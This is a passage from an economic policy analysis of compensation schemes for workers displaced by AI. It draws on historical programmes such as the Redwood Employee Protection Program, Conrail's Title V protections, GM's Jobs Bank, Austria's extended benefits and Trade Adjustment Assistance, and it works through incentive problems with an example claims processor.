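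Any charge for dismissing people also makes it riskier to hire them. If an employer sees a 30% chance of having to dismiss a new recruit, a charge of $12,480 adds about $3,700 to the expected cost of hiring. Kettemann and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Edward Lazear that, in a labour market without frictions, a suitable contract can cancel out any effect of severance, with the recruit accepting lower pay now in return for the promise of money later. In practice, recruits may not be able to afford lower pay, and minimum wages limit how far it can fall.

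The evidence on how severance pay affects total employment is mixed. Parsons found that the record of mandatory severance appears to rule out broad damage to employment, though he described the question as still under investigation. Simulations in a later paper by Kettemann and colleagues suggest that replacing severance with accounts could substantially reduce unemployment in countries where severance is high. For ordinary levels of severance, Parsons's conclusion deserves more weight because it rests on observed outcomes rather than a model. But employers in the past could rarely choose between hiring a 23-year-old and buying software that did most of her job. An employer that buys the software instead of hiring her owes no severance, but it would still owe the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas proposed on the automated job.

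### Paying employers to keep staff

A tax credit for keeping workers avoids this effect on hiring. The credits that Anthropic proposes would last several years and apply to workers moved into "substantially different roles". A $10,000 credit for keeping the claims processor gives the company as much reason to keep her as a $10,000 charge for dismissing her. The credit also makes her less risky to hire, and the state doesn't have to collect a charge from a company that may be bankrupt.

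A state that gives companies a credit for each displaced worker they keep also pays for workers they would have kept anyway. Suppose AI takes over the work of 100 people, and the company would move 60 of them to new roles without any help. If a credit of $10,000 per worker leads it to keep ten more, the state pays $700,000 for all 70, or $70,000 for each additional job saved. Limiting the credit to workers kept beyond the company's usual rate of redeployment would cost less, but nobody knows the usual rate for a technology this new.

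A company can also make an unchanged job look new by renaming the claims processor a "claims quality associate", and she would have no reason to object. Tax records can confirm that she is still on the payroll, but they don't show what work she does. A company that was going to replace its software anyway could qualify by describing the new version as AI.

During the pandemic, the United States offered employers an Employee Retention Credit of up to $26,000 for each worker they kept through a shutdown or a large fall in sales. The credit attracted so many dubious claims that the tax authority stopped processing new claims in September 2023, even though a fall in sales is easier to check than whether AI has changed someone's job.

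Research that Anthropic cites found that similar subsidies preserved jobs during recessions. Such subsidies make the most sense when demand will recover and the worker can return to her old job. The claims processor's old job will not come back, so keeping her on the payroll helps only if the company finds her other work that is worth paying for without the credit. The government could hold back half the credit and pay it only if she is still employed there a year after the first half runs out, which would give the company a reason to train her for a lasting job.

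## Income guarantees that replace most of a wage for years

A government can also pay a displaced worker close to her full wage for years, whether or not work is available. In the 1970s the United States promised this to timber workers in northern California and railway workers in the Northeast, after federal decisions put their jobs at risk.

### The Redwood programme

In March 1978 Congress added 48,000 acres to Redwood National Park, much of it timberland. The same law created the Redwood Employee Protection Program for workers who lost their jobs as a result. Until September 1984, those with at least five years' service could draw as much as they would have taken home from work, and anyone who had turned 60 by then could keep drawing benefits until 65. They could instead take a lump sum worth up to 72 weeks of benefits.

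It would have been hard to prove that the park had caused a particular layoff, so Congress required officials to treat any layoff by an affected employer between May 1977 and September 1980 as a result of the expansion. Workers sent home from a sawmill in bad weather therefore had the same claim as workers laid off because a mill had run out of trees. GAO's *Congress Should Scale Down Redwood Employee Program Benefits* (1980) estimated that at least 30% of those who qualified had done so during temporary cutbacks. But some employers outside the timber industry lost much of their business because of the park and could not get certified, so the people they laid off got nothing.

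Seniority normally protects long-serving workers from layoffs. Ahart (1980) testified to Congress for GAO, in *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance*, that Redwood workers appeared to be using their seniority to be laid off first. One employer said that 46 of its 47 workers aged 55 or older had asked for a layoff. Six of the seven employers GAO contacted gave examples of such requests, and employers said that workers thought them uncooperative if they refused.

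The age rule helps explain why so many in that group wanted to be laid off. Anyone who had turned 55 by the end of September 1979 would reach 60 before the September 1984 deadline. For most of those 47 workers, a layoff therefore meant full pay until 65, while a 50-year-old could count on less than five years of it.

Officials had expected no more than about 1,000 people to lose their jobs, but almost 6,000 applied. By December 1988 the programme had spent about $104 million on 3,500 people, or roughly $30,000 each, according to GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993). Some collected benefits and then returned to the employer that had laid them off.

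Only 432 of the 3,500 workers, about 12%, enrolled in retraining. Workers did not have to train to get the money, and the Department of Labor took 14 months to issue the retraining rules, by which time officials had lost touch with many of them. About 95% of those who enrolled finished their courses, which officials attributed to the weekly benefits trainees could draw while they studied.

Union representatives and workers accepted that the money might have influenced some people but generally denied that it had reduced anyone's will to work. GAO relied largely on interviews and case files, and it had no comparison group of similar timber workers without the guarantee. By 1993 the programme's individual records were gone, so GAO could not find out what happened to the people the programme had paid.

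Jobs were also scarce. In Del Norte County, the smaller of the two counties most affected, timber employment fell from 1,475 in 1978 to 350 in 1992, and the local economy did not stabilise until the state built a prison there. A shortage of jobs could explain why people stayed on benefits for years, but not why people who still had jobs asked to be laid off. That makes the layoff requests the most convincing part of GAO's evidence.

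### When a layoff pays better than the job

A worker with a guarantee of full pay keeps her income when she loses her job, and she gains free time. Under the Redwood rules, she could also end up with more cash than before. She lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar she earned if she went back to timber work, but only 50 cents if she found work outside the industry.

The table applies these rules to the claims processor, who earned $60,000, and compares the results with a guarantee of half her pay. The figures are before tax.

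| Her situation | Income if full pay is guaranteed | Income if half pay is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her old job | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Has no job | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Takes another insurance job at $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Takes a job outside insurance at $40,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |

If the scheme guarantees her full pay, another insurance job adds nothing to her income, but a job outside insurance makes her $20,000 better off than if she had kept her old job. If it guarantees half her pay, she is best off keeping her old job, and if she loses it, she still gains by taking a new one.

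In general, let W be her old wage, w the wage she could earn outside the industry, and r the share of her old pay that the scheme guarantees. Until her benefit falls to zero, her total income is rW + w/2. This is more than her old wage if

w > 2(1 − r)W

If the scheme guarantees 75% of her pay, she gains by swapping her old job for any outside job that pays more than $30,000. If it guarantees all of her pay, she gains by taking any paid outside job.

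The 50-cent rule is sensible for someone who has already lost her job, since it rewards her for leaving a shrinking industry. But workers in the redwoods could also arrange the layoff. Ahart recommended that workers in special programmes first use up their ordinary unemployment benefits and then draw about the same amount for up to another year. At the time, most states replaced about half of gross pay, up to a limit, so the change would have moved people from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one.

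GAO also interviewed 3,000 people on ordinary unemployment benefits. Those whose benefits and other income replaced more than 75% of their take-home income claimed for over two weeks longer than the rest and were nearly twice as likely to have quit their last job. This fits the table, but people with other income may differ from those without it. For example, a second earner in the household makes it easier both to quit and to wait for a good offer.

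### Full pay until 65 on the railways

In April 1976 Conrail, a new company financed by the government, took over six bankrupt railways. Title V of the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 let workers harmed by the reorganisation receive their full average pay, up to $2,500 a month. Those with at least five years' service could receive it until they were 65, so a 25-year-old could have drawn it for 40 years.

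Only people who already worked for one of the bankrupt railways on January 2, 1974 qualified for protection at Conrail. This cut-off kept the protection from drawing new workers into a declining industry, but the protection gave those who qualified little financial reason to leave.

By March 1978 Conrail had declared 95 of its 103 marine employees surplus. It could not require them to take other work, because the law barred it from transferring union members to vacancies that needed different skills. They could collect full pay until they retired, and Conrail expected this to cost almost $23 million by 2010, or about $240,000 each. The pay guarantee and the limit on transfers might each have been reasonable alone, but together they made idleness the default. The case offers little evidence about whether the 95 wanted to work.

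Congress had set aside $250 million for the whole programme. It had expected most of the money to go on lump sums for people who left, according to GAO's *Proposed Amendments to Title V of the Regional Rail Reorganization Act* (1980). But the lump sum for longer-serving workers was capped at $20,000, only eight months of the maximum monthly payment. A well-paid worker who expected to need help for longer than that had a strong incentive to choose monthly payments, and these made up most of the cost.

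By December 1979, estimates of the eventual cost ranged from $884 million to $1.7 billion, and GAO considered none of them reliable (*Employee Protection Provisions of the Rail Act Need Change*, 1979). Comparable federal schemes protected workers for only six years. When payments can last for decades, slightly misjudging how many people will keep receiving them can throw the budget off by a very large amount.

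In 1978, Conrail agreed with the United Transportation Union to run trains with smaller crews, and it offered separation payments to workers who gave up their jobs. It expected to charge about $60 million of these payments to the Title V fund, nearly a quarter of the fund's original budget, according to GAO's *Conrail's Attempts To Control Labor Costs And Improve Its Labor Productivity* (1980). The fund had run out by February 1980, and the government asked Congress for another $235 million.

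GAO accepted that this was legal but argued that Congress had meant the money for harm from Conrail's creation, not for later efficiency deals. Conrail replied that the payments would probably save public money, because anyone who took a lump sum gave up the right to monthly payments. That is true of a worker who would otherwise have drawn monthly payments for years, but if he would have stayed on a train crew, the fund was paying for Conrail's own cost-cutting. A fund for AI displacement would face the same problem if employers could charge it for any later reorganisation that involved some AI.

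### The General Motors Jobs Bank

An employer has less reason to exaggerate displacement when it pays for the guarantee itself. In 1984 the big three American carmakers agreed with the United Auto Workers to create the Jobs Bank, which gave full pay and benefits to workers whose jobs disappeared because of new technology, higher productivity or outsourcing. Workers also qualified if an ordinary layoff lasted more than 48 weeks. Many in the Jobs Bank did community service or took courses, while others watched films or did crosswords, according to NPR's *Idled Auto Workers Tap the Jobs Bank* (2006).

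The carmakers hoped that workers with this protection would stop resisting more efficient methods. The union hoped that companies would find work for people they had to pay anyway. A Detroit Free Press survey, which the Sun Journal carried in January 2005, put the number of such workers at about 10,000 at the three carmakers and the parts maker Delphi, at an average cost of about $130,000 each.

At that price, a robot that replaced a worker saved the company nothing on his pay until he retired, left or filled another vacancy. The employer's share of the loss, e, was above 1, because most displaced workers can earn something elsewhere and so lose less than their full pay. The newspaper figures don't show whether this stopped any worthwhile automation, or how many of the 10,000 would otherwise have found jobs. Some workers told the Free Press that they enjoyed being paid not to work, and others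 found it frustrating and embarrassing.

The Jobs Bank also let workers refuse any job more than 50 miles from their old plant, though they had to accept openings closer than that. General Motors closed its factory in Van Nuys, California, in 1992 and tried repeatedly to buy its workers out or attract them to plants in other states. The last of them left the Jobs Bank only in late 2004, when they retired, died or took another job. Workers who already have full pay at home will need a large bonus to move, and carmakers across the industry offered up to $60,000 over three years.

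The cost also rose when the companies sold fewer cars. General Motors had 20,200 people in the Jobs Bank in 1993, after a recession, and about 3,500 in 2005. In 2006 its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, said the company could not sustain the cost of $400 million a year. Union officials replied that the company should put the people to work.

The guarantee ended when General Motors nearly collapsed, which was when workers were most likely to need it. The federal government made ending the Jobs Bank a condition of its rescue loans, and in February 2009 the last 1,600 workers in the program moved to a mix of state unemployment benefits and company payments worth about 72% of their wages (Workforce, *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors*, 2009).

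### Early retirement in Austria

Someone who draws benefits for four years may be looking for work slowly or may have retired. The American records can't show which, but an Austrian study can. In June 1988 Austria tried to protect older workers from a crisis in the steel industry by raising the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from one year to four. The extension applied to people aged 50 or older in certain regions who had worked for at least 15 of the previous 25 years. Austria closed the scheme to new claimants in some regions in January 1992 and in the rest in August 1993.

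Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller (2015), in *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement*, compared men who lost their jobs in these regions with similar men elsewhere, before, during and after the scheme. They counted a man as retired only if he went from unemployment benefits to a disability or old-age pension and never again earned more than about €300 a month. A man who took three years to find a job therefore did not count as retired.

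The scheme raised the share of men who retired early by 15.6 percentage points among those aged 50 to 54 and by 14.5 points among those aged 55 to 57. Both effects disappeared once the scheme closed.

These benefits replaced only about 55% of a worker's previous take-home pay, far less than the Redwood or Conrail payments, but they lasted long enough for some older workers to stay on them until they could get a pension. Austria applied looser rules for disability pensions from age 55, so a man who lost his job at 51 could now draw unemployment benefits until then. Old-age pensions began at 60, and a special benefit for the unemployed already covered the year before. A man of 55 could therefore draw four years of ordinary benefits, then a year of the special one, and never work again. Before the scheme, he could not have done this until 58.

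Early retirement followed these thresholds closely. The scheme had no significant effect on men of 58 and 59, who could already reach a pension without the longer benefits. Women could draw old-age pensions from 55, so those aged 50 to 52 needed the extra years of benefits to reach one, and the scheme raised their early retirement by 28.6 percentage points. It had no effect on women of 53 and 54, who did not need the extra years. If the steel crisis had been driving people out of work for good, it would probably have affected the men of 58 and 59 and the women of 53 and 54 too. The results barely changed when the comparison covered only people who lived within 30 minutes' drive of a regional border.

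Some of the men would have left work anyway. Among those aged 55 to 57, the share who went onto disability pensions fell by 9.5 percentage points, because they could now live on unemployment benefits until they drew an old-age pension. The savings on disability pensions offset part of the scheme's cost.

Employers and workers also timed job losses around changes to the scheme. Job losses among older workers in the eligible regions jumped in the last quarter of 1991, just before the first cut to the scheme, and rose again in the months before it closed. The extra losses were concentrated among well-paid, long-serving workers and in the machinery industry. An earlier study that Inderbitzin and colleagues cite argued that firms had used the scheme to shed expensive older staff. Announcing a closing date a few weeks ahead, as Austria did, gives employers and workers time to arrange more dismissals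 before the scheme ends.

Inderbitzin and colleagues then applied the Baily–Chetty formula, adding the cost of the pensions that people went on to claim. The longer benefits were worth their cost only if γ, a measure of how much people dislike risk, was above 2.25. Estimates of γ based on how people choose their working hours are usually below 1, so the scheme was probably too generous. Because γ is hard to measure, this conclusion is much less certain than the finding that people retired.

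The United States has the same thresholds. It relaxes its disability rules at 55 and lets people draw a reduced retirement pension from 62. A six-year guarantee for the claims processor, who is 56, would last until she could draw that pension. The 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill would not, but they could for a 61-year-old colleague. Leaving work early may be the best choice for a worker that close to retirement whose occupation has disappeared, and openly offering an early pension would at least let the government decide how much to pay.

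## Deciding whose job loss counts as caused by AI

The Redwood law did not require officials to prove what had caused each layoff, and the programme ended up paying people who had been sent home because of bad weather. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers displaced by imports, could pay benefits under the Trade Act of 1974 only after the Labor Department had investigated the employer and found imports partly to blame. A benefit reserved for workers displaced by AI would need a similar investigation, but the evidence would be worse, because customs officers record how many shoes enter the country, while only an insurance company knows how many claims its AI system handles.

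### How TAA established the cause

Workers or their union first petitioned on behalf of everyone in a plant or division. As Ahart told Congress in 1980, the Secretary of Labor then had to find that many of them had lost their jobs or soon might, that the firm's sales or output had fallen, and that imports of competing goods had "contributed importantly" to both. Each worker then applied to her state for the money, which could replace 70% of her pay for a year.

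Imports did not have to be the main cause, but even this looser test was hard to apply. Ahart said that job losses often had several causes, such as a recession, poor management or outdated plants. For example, a shoe factory with 30-year-old machines could lose its customers to a cheaper foreign rival when it might have kept them with newer machines.

GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) found that the department lacked specific criteria and had interpreted the law inconsistently, so two groups with similar evidence could get different decisions. Most non-union workers did not know the programme existed. GAO also objected to a rule that excluded some suppliers. If imported coats closed a coat factory, workers who made its zips could qualify if they worked in the company's own workshop, but not if they worked for an independent supplier.

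### Money that arrived after the layoff

GAO then studied a nationwide sample representing 242,000 workers. On average, they received their first payment 488 days after their layoff. They took 221 days to petition, the department took 112 to certify them, and the individual applications took the rest. By the time the first payment arrived, 71% had returned to work. When GAO interviewed the sample, 90% of those who had not retired were working, and the figure was 99% for those who made transport equipment.

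GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974* (1978) found that most affected workers in New England eventually went back to their original employers. GAO's *Problems in Assisting Auto Workers* found that few car workers used the training or job-search help, because most were already back at work or willing to wait for a recall. Officials could use the causal test to determine that imports had hurt a firm, but not which workers would need a new occupation.

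Officials in 32 of 38 states told GAO that the payments discouraged work to some degree. Because of the long delay, most first-time recipients were back at work before they received any money, so the payments are unlikely to have discouraged them from working. But someone who had already collected once might count on the money during her next layoff.

The Labor Department replied that workers had caused about two-thirds of the delay by petitioning and applying late. It said it was completing at least 80% of its investigations within the 60-day legal limit by 1979. Even so, 62% of the people who applied that year already had jobs, and a faster investigation doesn't help workers who don't know they can request one.

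### What Congress changed

Dorn's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* describes how claims from car and steel workers grew rapidly after 1974 and led the Reagan administration to call for reform. In 1981 Congress made the change Ahart had recommended, so that TAA payments began only after ordinary unemployment benefits ran out and were no higher than those benefits.

The waiting period sorted workers better than the causal test had. A car worker whose plant reopened after ten weeks now got only ordinary benefits. Someone still out of work after 26 weeks had probably lost her job for good, whatever the cause.

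In 1988 Congress made training a condition of the payments for most recipients. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the money as income support for workers enrolled in training. The training requirement keeps out people who are only waiting to be recalled to their old jobs, since few of them want to take a course. But it also gives workers who could find a job without training a reason to enrol. If the claims processor had a promising interview next month but could start a course on Monday, she might take the course to protect her income.

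### Unequal treatment and the end of certification

For a year from July 2021, TAA went back to narrower rules. According to the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025), more than 40,000 workers, mostly in services, became ineligible. If the claims processor's employer had moved her work to India that autumn, she would have got nothing, because she did not make goods. About 23,000 factory workers lost eligibility because their employers had moved production to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China. A move to Mexico, which has such an agreement, would not have disqualified them.

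The department estimated that the narrower rules denied about 8,000 workers a year access to training worth $13,000 on average and income support worth $23,000. If its figures are comparable, only about one in eight of the excluded workers would have used those benefits.

The end of certification in July 2022 hurt workers whom the department had already certified but whose employers had not yet dismissed them. Electrolux, for example, had 1,925 such workers in Tennessee, who lost their benefits because they had not lost their jobs by then.

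Workers have continued to petition, and by March 2025 the Department of Labor had 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it could not investigate. Some came from a restaurant chain and a convenience-store chain, where it isn't obvious how imports could have caused job losses. In May 2025 the department shut its online petition system, so workers must now petition by fax or email. The Office of Representative Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would restore the programme and let a single worker petition for her group. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, and recommends learning from this before designing anything similar for AI.

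### Two causes at once

An AI test would have a problem that better records can't solve. Suppose the insurance company has 100 claims processors. Its AI system halves the time each claim takes, and in the same year the company loses 30% of its customers, so it now needs 35 processors and dismisses 65.

If the customers had left first, the company would have needed 70 processors, so their departure eliminated 30 jobs and AI eliminated the other 35. If AI had come first, the company would have needed 50, so AI eliminated 50 jobs and the loss of customers eliminated 15. Both calculations are correct, but AI's share of the 65 job losses is 54% in the first and 77% in the second, and neither identifies which workers AI displaced. Under a test like TAA's, all 65 could qualify because AI "contributed importantly" to their dismissals.

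A federal discussion draft would nonetheless require employers to estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to AI when it is a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Employers would include the estimate in the layoff notice that US law requires 60 days in advance, along with a description of the AI and a list of any retraining they had offered. The draft would also order a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program" based on TAA.

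### What the label is worth to the employer

An employer with this much freedom can attribute as many dismissals to AI as it likes. If Wyden's Transition Wages paid $800 a week for the full 26 weeks, the AI label would be worth $20,800 to each of the 65 workers, or about $1.35 million in total. The label would cost the employer nothing, so it would probably blame AI for all 65 dismissals.

Now suppose the company owes a tax of about $21,000 for each job it reports as automated, as in the illustration based on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. It would report 35 automated jobs rather than 50 and save about $315,000. If it also expected protests, it might try to report none.

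Investors, however, give companies a reason to blame AI, because dismissing 65 people on account of AI makes a company sound efficient, while dismissing them because customers are leaving makes it sound troubled. Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada has accused companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out". *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), published by his office, describes a bill that would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results.

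The 142,393 job cuts that US employers had attributed to AI by November 2026 come from public announcements, in which employers care most about impressing investors. New York also collects this information through its layoff notices. State law generally requires employers with at least 50 workers to give 90 days' notice of layoffs, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*, and the notice form includes a question about whether automation such as AI contributed. An employer gains nothing by answering yes and may annoy its remaining staff. The true number of job cuts caused by AI could easily lie between the number employers announce and the number they report on the form.

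GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* examines six federal bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Economists also disagree about the aggregate figures. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations began to fall as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before companies had worked out how to use it. This suggests something else caused at least the first part of the decline.

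Disclosure would still be worth having for research, because it costs little and no payment depends on it. Congress could encourage honest reporting by requiring each company to give the same figure to shareholders, the Labor Department and any tax authority. The insurance company could then no longer blame AI for 65 job losses in one report and 35 in another. But if the figure later triggered benefits or taxes, past reports would be a poor guide to what employers would report.

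### Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance

In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a successor to TAA for AI, with two parts. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A small Digital Dividend would go to everyone, and the government could increase it if jobs became scarce across the economy. She argues that generous support generally has only limited effects on work, and that these effects matter less if there are few jobs to take.

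Unlike the dividend, the insurance requires a test of whether AI caused the job loss. One way to decide who qualifies would be to certify groups of workers, as TAA does. The Labor Department would then have to reconstruct decisions like the insurance company's at thousands of employers, which would hold nearly all the evidence.

Officials could instead draw up a list of occupations and presume that AI caused any dismissal from them. This would be much faster, and no single worker could change the list. However, trade associations and unions would lobby to add their members' occupations, and an employer could help a departing worker by changing her job title to one on the list.

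A list would also have to predict which jobs AI will take. Researchers can estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could do, but these estimates don't show whether employers will dismiss anyone. According to The Argument, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested about ten years ago that people should stop training as radiologists. A list from that time might have put radiologists at the top, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever.

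Exposure is also a poor guide to need. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026) counts 37.1 million highly exposed American workers. About 70% of them are in jobs whose workers can, on average, cope well with changing jobs. Another 6.1 million of them, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are held back by low savings, few local openings, narrow skills or their age. The 56-year-old claims processor is probably in this group. A list based on exposure alone would cover about six times as many people as the group contains.

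How a scheme raises money can create a separate labelling problem. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes that companies that use more AI pay more into an insurance fund. They would pay whether or not they had displaced anyone, so they would gain nothing by lying about dismissals. But a company could try to lower its payments by outsourcing work to a contractor that uses AI, as a health insurer might do with claims processing. The article concedes that the charge might discourage useful innovation, especially at small firms.

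### Paying whatever the cause

A causal test works worst when the cause is rare. Suppose 1,000 displaced workers apply for an AI benefit, AI displaced 100 of them, and officials judge 90% of cases correctly. They approve 90 of the 100 genuine claims and 90 of the other 900, so half the approvals are mistakes. If AI had displaced 500 of the 1,000, only a tenth of the approvals would be mistakes. As AI displaces more people, a larger share of approvals is correct, but the test also excludes fewer of the unemployed and saves less money.

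A budget of $2 million would give the 100 genuine claimants $20,000 each if officials never made mistakes. With the 90% test, 180 people would get about $11,100 each, and with no test, 1,000 people would get $2,000 each. The 100 would receive much less without a test, but the other 900 have also lost their jobs and have the same rent to pay.

The Argument rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and favours stronger unemployment insurance for everyone, mainly because nobody knows whether AI will mostly hurt beginners or people in mid-career, and a programme designed for one group could miss the other. Wyden's bill combines the two approaches, according to the Senate Finance Committee's description. Its higher and longer unemployment benefits would be available whatever the cause of the job loss, and only the Transition Wages would depend on whether AI or other technological change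 caused it.

The best argument for special treatment is that someone whose whole occupation disappears loses more than someone who can do the same job elsewhere. But TAA's record suggests that it would be better to identify people with lasting losses directly. A government could offer retraining and extra support to anyone still out of work after 26 weeks, regardless of whether their employer had bought an AI system or lost its customers. Some people might stay out of work longer to qualify, as the older Austrians did when four years of benefits could take them to a pension.

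Employers and workers can still manipulate a benefit that doesn't depend on whether AI caused the job loss, by recording a resignation as a dismissal or staging a dismissal. But they would no longer have to agree on a false reason for the job loss, and officials could concentrate on whether the job had really ended.

Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover freelancers or people who have never had a job. The 2025 bill that Wyden's builds on would have given them a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). A 23-year-old who had never been hired could have drawn $6,500 over the usual 26 weeks. Claimants would have had to look for work, which is easy to fake, but $250 a week would have given them little reason to turn down a job.

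Even a better unemployment insurance system may not be enough. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the system's designers never meant it to handle large, prolonged disruptions or retraining. If AI left few jobs to return to, unemployed workers would eventually use up their benefits.

### Letting an index decide

A government can add weeks of benefits automatically when a published statistic crosses a threshold. The 2025 bill would have added 13 weeks when a state's unemployment rate, or the national rate, averaged at least 5.5% over three months. The extension would have grown to 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The first 13 weeks would also have started if the national rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year.

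No employer or worker can do much to move these rates, though Congress can change the thresholds. The benefits themselves can raise the rates slightly. People must look for work to collect benefits, so a longer extension keeps some people in the unemployment count who would otherwise have stopped looking.

The extra trigger for a rising rate would respond to a sudden rise in unemployment but not a slow one. Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI raises unemployment by two percentage points. If the rate started at 4.0% and rose that much over two years, it would set off the trigger within months. If the rise took ten years, the rate would climb by only 0.2 points a year, and nobody would get extra weeks until it reached 5.5%.

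An unemployment trigger also misses people whose job losses are local or confined to one occupation. Suppose insurers dismiss 20,000 claims processors in a state with two million workers and 4.0% unemployment. The state's rate rises to 5.0%, which is below the first threshold, and the national rate barely changes. The 20,000 get no extra weeks of benefits even though every insurer in the state has stopped hiring. But during a recession, a cook whose restaurant will reopen in the spring could qualify for the full extension.

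Alex Bores, a New York politician, has proposed an AI Dividend that would also depend on an index. A dividend for everyone would reach the 20,000 claims processors once the index triggered it, but it would pay their employed neighbours just as much. Companies could hold down an index of AI profits by reporting the profits in another country, but they would find it much harder to influence one based on national employment.

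The economist Robin Hanson describes a private version of index insurance on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Someone splits a global fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. Holders of the first claim get the whole fund if automation takes most jobs by a set date. Otherwise, holders of the second get it. Workers buy the first claim as insurance. Investors buy the second at a discount and earn a higher return if most people keep their jobs.

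This solves two problems that have made other schemes fail. The money is already in the fund, so no insurer can go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. Adverse selection should also be slight, because the claims processor knows no more than an investor about whether automation will take most jobs in the country, even if she knows that her own department is about to close.

The difficulty is the trigger, which in Hanson's example is a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. American participation could drop from roughly 60% to 40%, with a third of the workforce gone, and the insurance would not pay. A displaced worker could still sell her claim early, for a good price if investors expected the collapse to continue but for very little if they expected a recovery.

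Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but the payout would replace only one year's pay. The claims processor earns $60,000 and has nine years left until she turns 65, so replacing her pay until then would take $540,000. Insuring that amount against a 1% yearly risk would cost her about $5,400 a year, or 9% of her salary, though she would pay less as she got older. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy the claims for their employees, and that cities or regions could buy some for their residents, including people who have never had a job.

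## Wage insurance and the pay of the next job

An index can show that many people have lost work, but not how much each has lost. Wage insurance measures each worker's loss by the pay of her next job. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it as a pilot from 2002 and permanently from 2009, to workers who lost their jobs to trade and were at least 50 when they found new ones.

If w₀ is the old wage, w the new one and φ the share of the gap that the scheme covers, the yearly payment is

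φ(w₀ − w)

TAA set φ at one half and paid for up to two years. If the claims processor's salary falls from $60,000 to $44,000, the gap is $16,000, so the payment is $8,000 a year and her income is $52,000.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) also describes two limits on TAA payments. A worker could receive no more than $12,000 in total between 2009 and 2011, and $10,000 after that. Under the later rules, the claims processor's payments would stop after 15 months. Workers received nothing if their new jobs paid more than $55,000 a year, later lowered to $50,000.

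The table shows her income over two years, including any payments, at five possible new salaries.

| New salary | No insurance | Half the gap, no limits | Half the gap, TAA's later limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| $44,000 | $88,000 | $104,000 | $98,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| $51,000 | $102,000 | $111,000 | $102,000 |
| $55,000 | $110,000 | $115,000 | $110,000 |

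### What the payment rewards

Suppose she has a job offer at $44,000 a year today and expects one at $54,000 if she keeps looking for six months. Waiting would bring her about $91,000 over two years, made up of about $10,000 in unemployment benefits and 18 months of the higher salary. Today's offer would bring $88,000 over the same period, so without wage insurance she waits. Wage insurance under TAA's later rules would add $10,000 to that, for a total of $98,000, so she takes today's offer.

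She returns to work six months sooner, but from the third year she earns $10,000 a year less than she could have, unless her pay catches up. The government spends about $10,000 whether it pays wage insurance or unemployment benefits. It collects a little more tax over the first two years, when she earns a total of $88,000 instead of $81,000, and less in each later year that her pay stays lower. The case for wage insurance therefore depends heavily on whether people who return to work sooner end up in worse-paid jobs.

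TAA gave workers another reason to find work quickly. The two-year payment period began when a worker found a job or when her ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Someone who found work six months after her benefits ended could receive payments for only 18 months.

Covering half the gap also halves the reward for choosing the better-paid of two jobs, but TAA's cap removes this problem for the claims processor. The insurance eventually pays her the same $10,000 for any job at $50,000 or less, so within that range she keeps all of any extra pay. It works like a fixed bonus for going back to work. But most recipients had smaller losses, and 85% never reached the cap.

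The earnings limit has a worse effect on her. Starting at $51,000 instead of $50,000 costs her $8,000 over two years, and she needs $55,000 to be as well off as at $50,000. The limit can't hurt workers whose old wage was below $50,000, because their payments fall to zero before they reach it. The simplest remedy is to drop the limit and keep the cap, since payments already shrink as the new wage approaches the old one.

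The claims processor would also gain by hiding part of a $54,000 salary. If her new employer records $50,000 and pays the other $4,000 in cash, she collects $10,000 over two years that she would not otherwise get. A large company is unlikely to falsify its payroll for that sum, but a small family business might. TAA also covered people who became self-employed, and officials had to estimate their wages.

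TAA left overtime, bonuses and severance out of its wage calculations, so workers could not inflate their old wage with a large final bonus. But the same rule may have let new employers keep the recorded new wage down by paying part of the worker's compensation as a bonus.

### How an employer could take the subsidy

Suppose $44,000 is the lowest salary the claims processor would accept without insurance. If a scheme covers half the gap between her old and new salaries, with no cap, a job at $28,000 gives her the same income because the state adds $16,000 a year. An employer that knows this can offer her $28,000, so the state's $16,000 goes to lowering the employer's wage bill and she is no better off.

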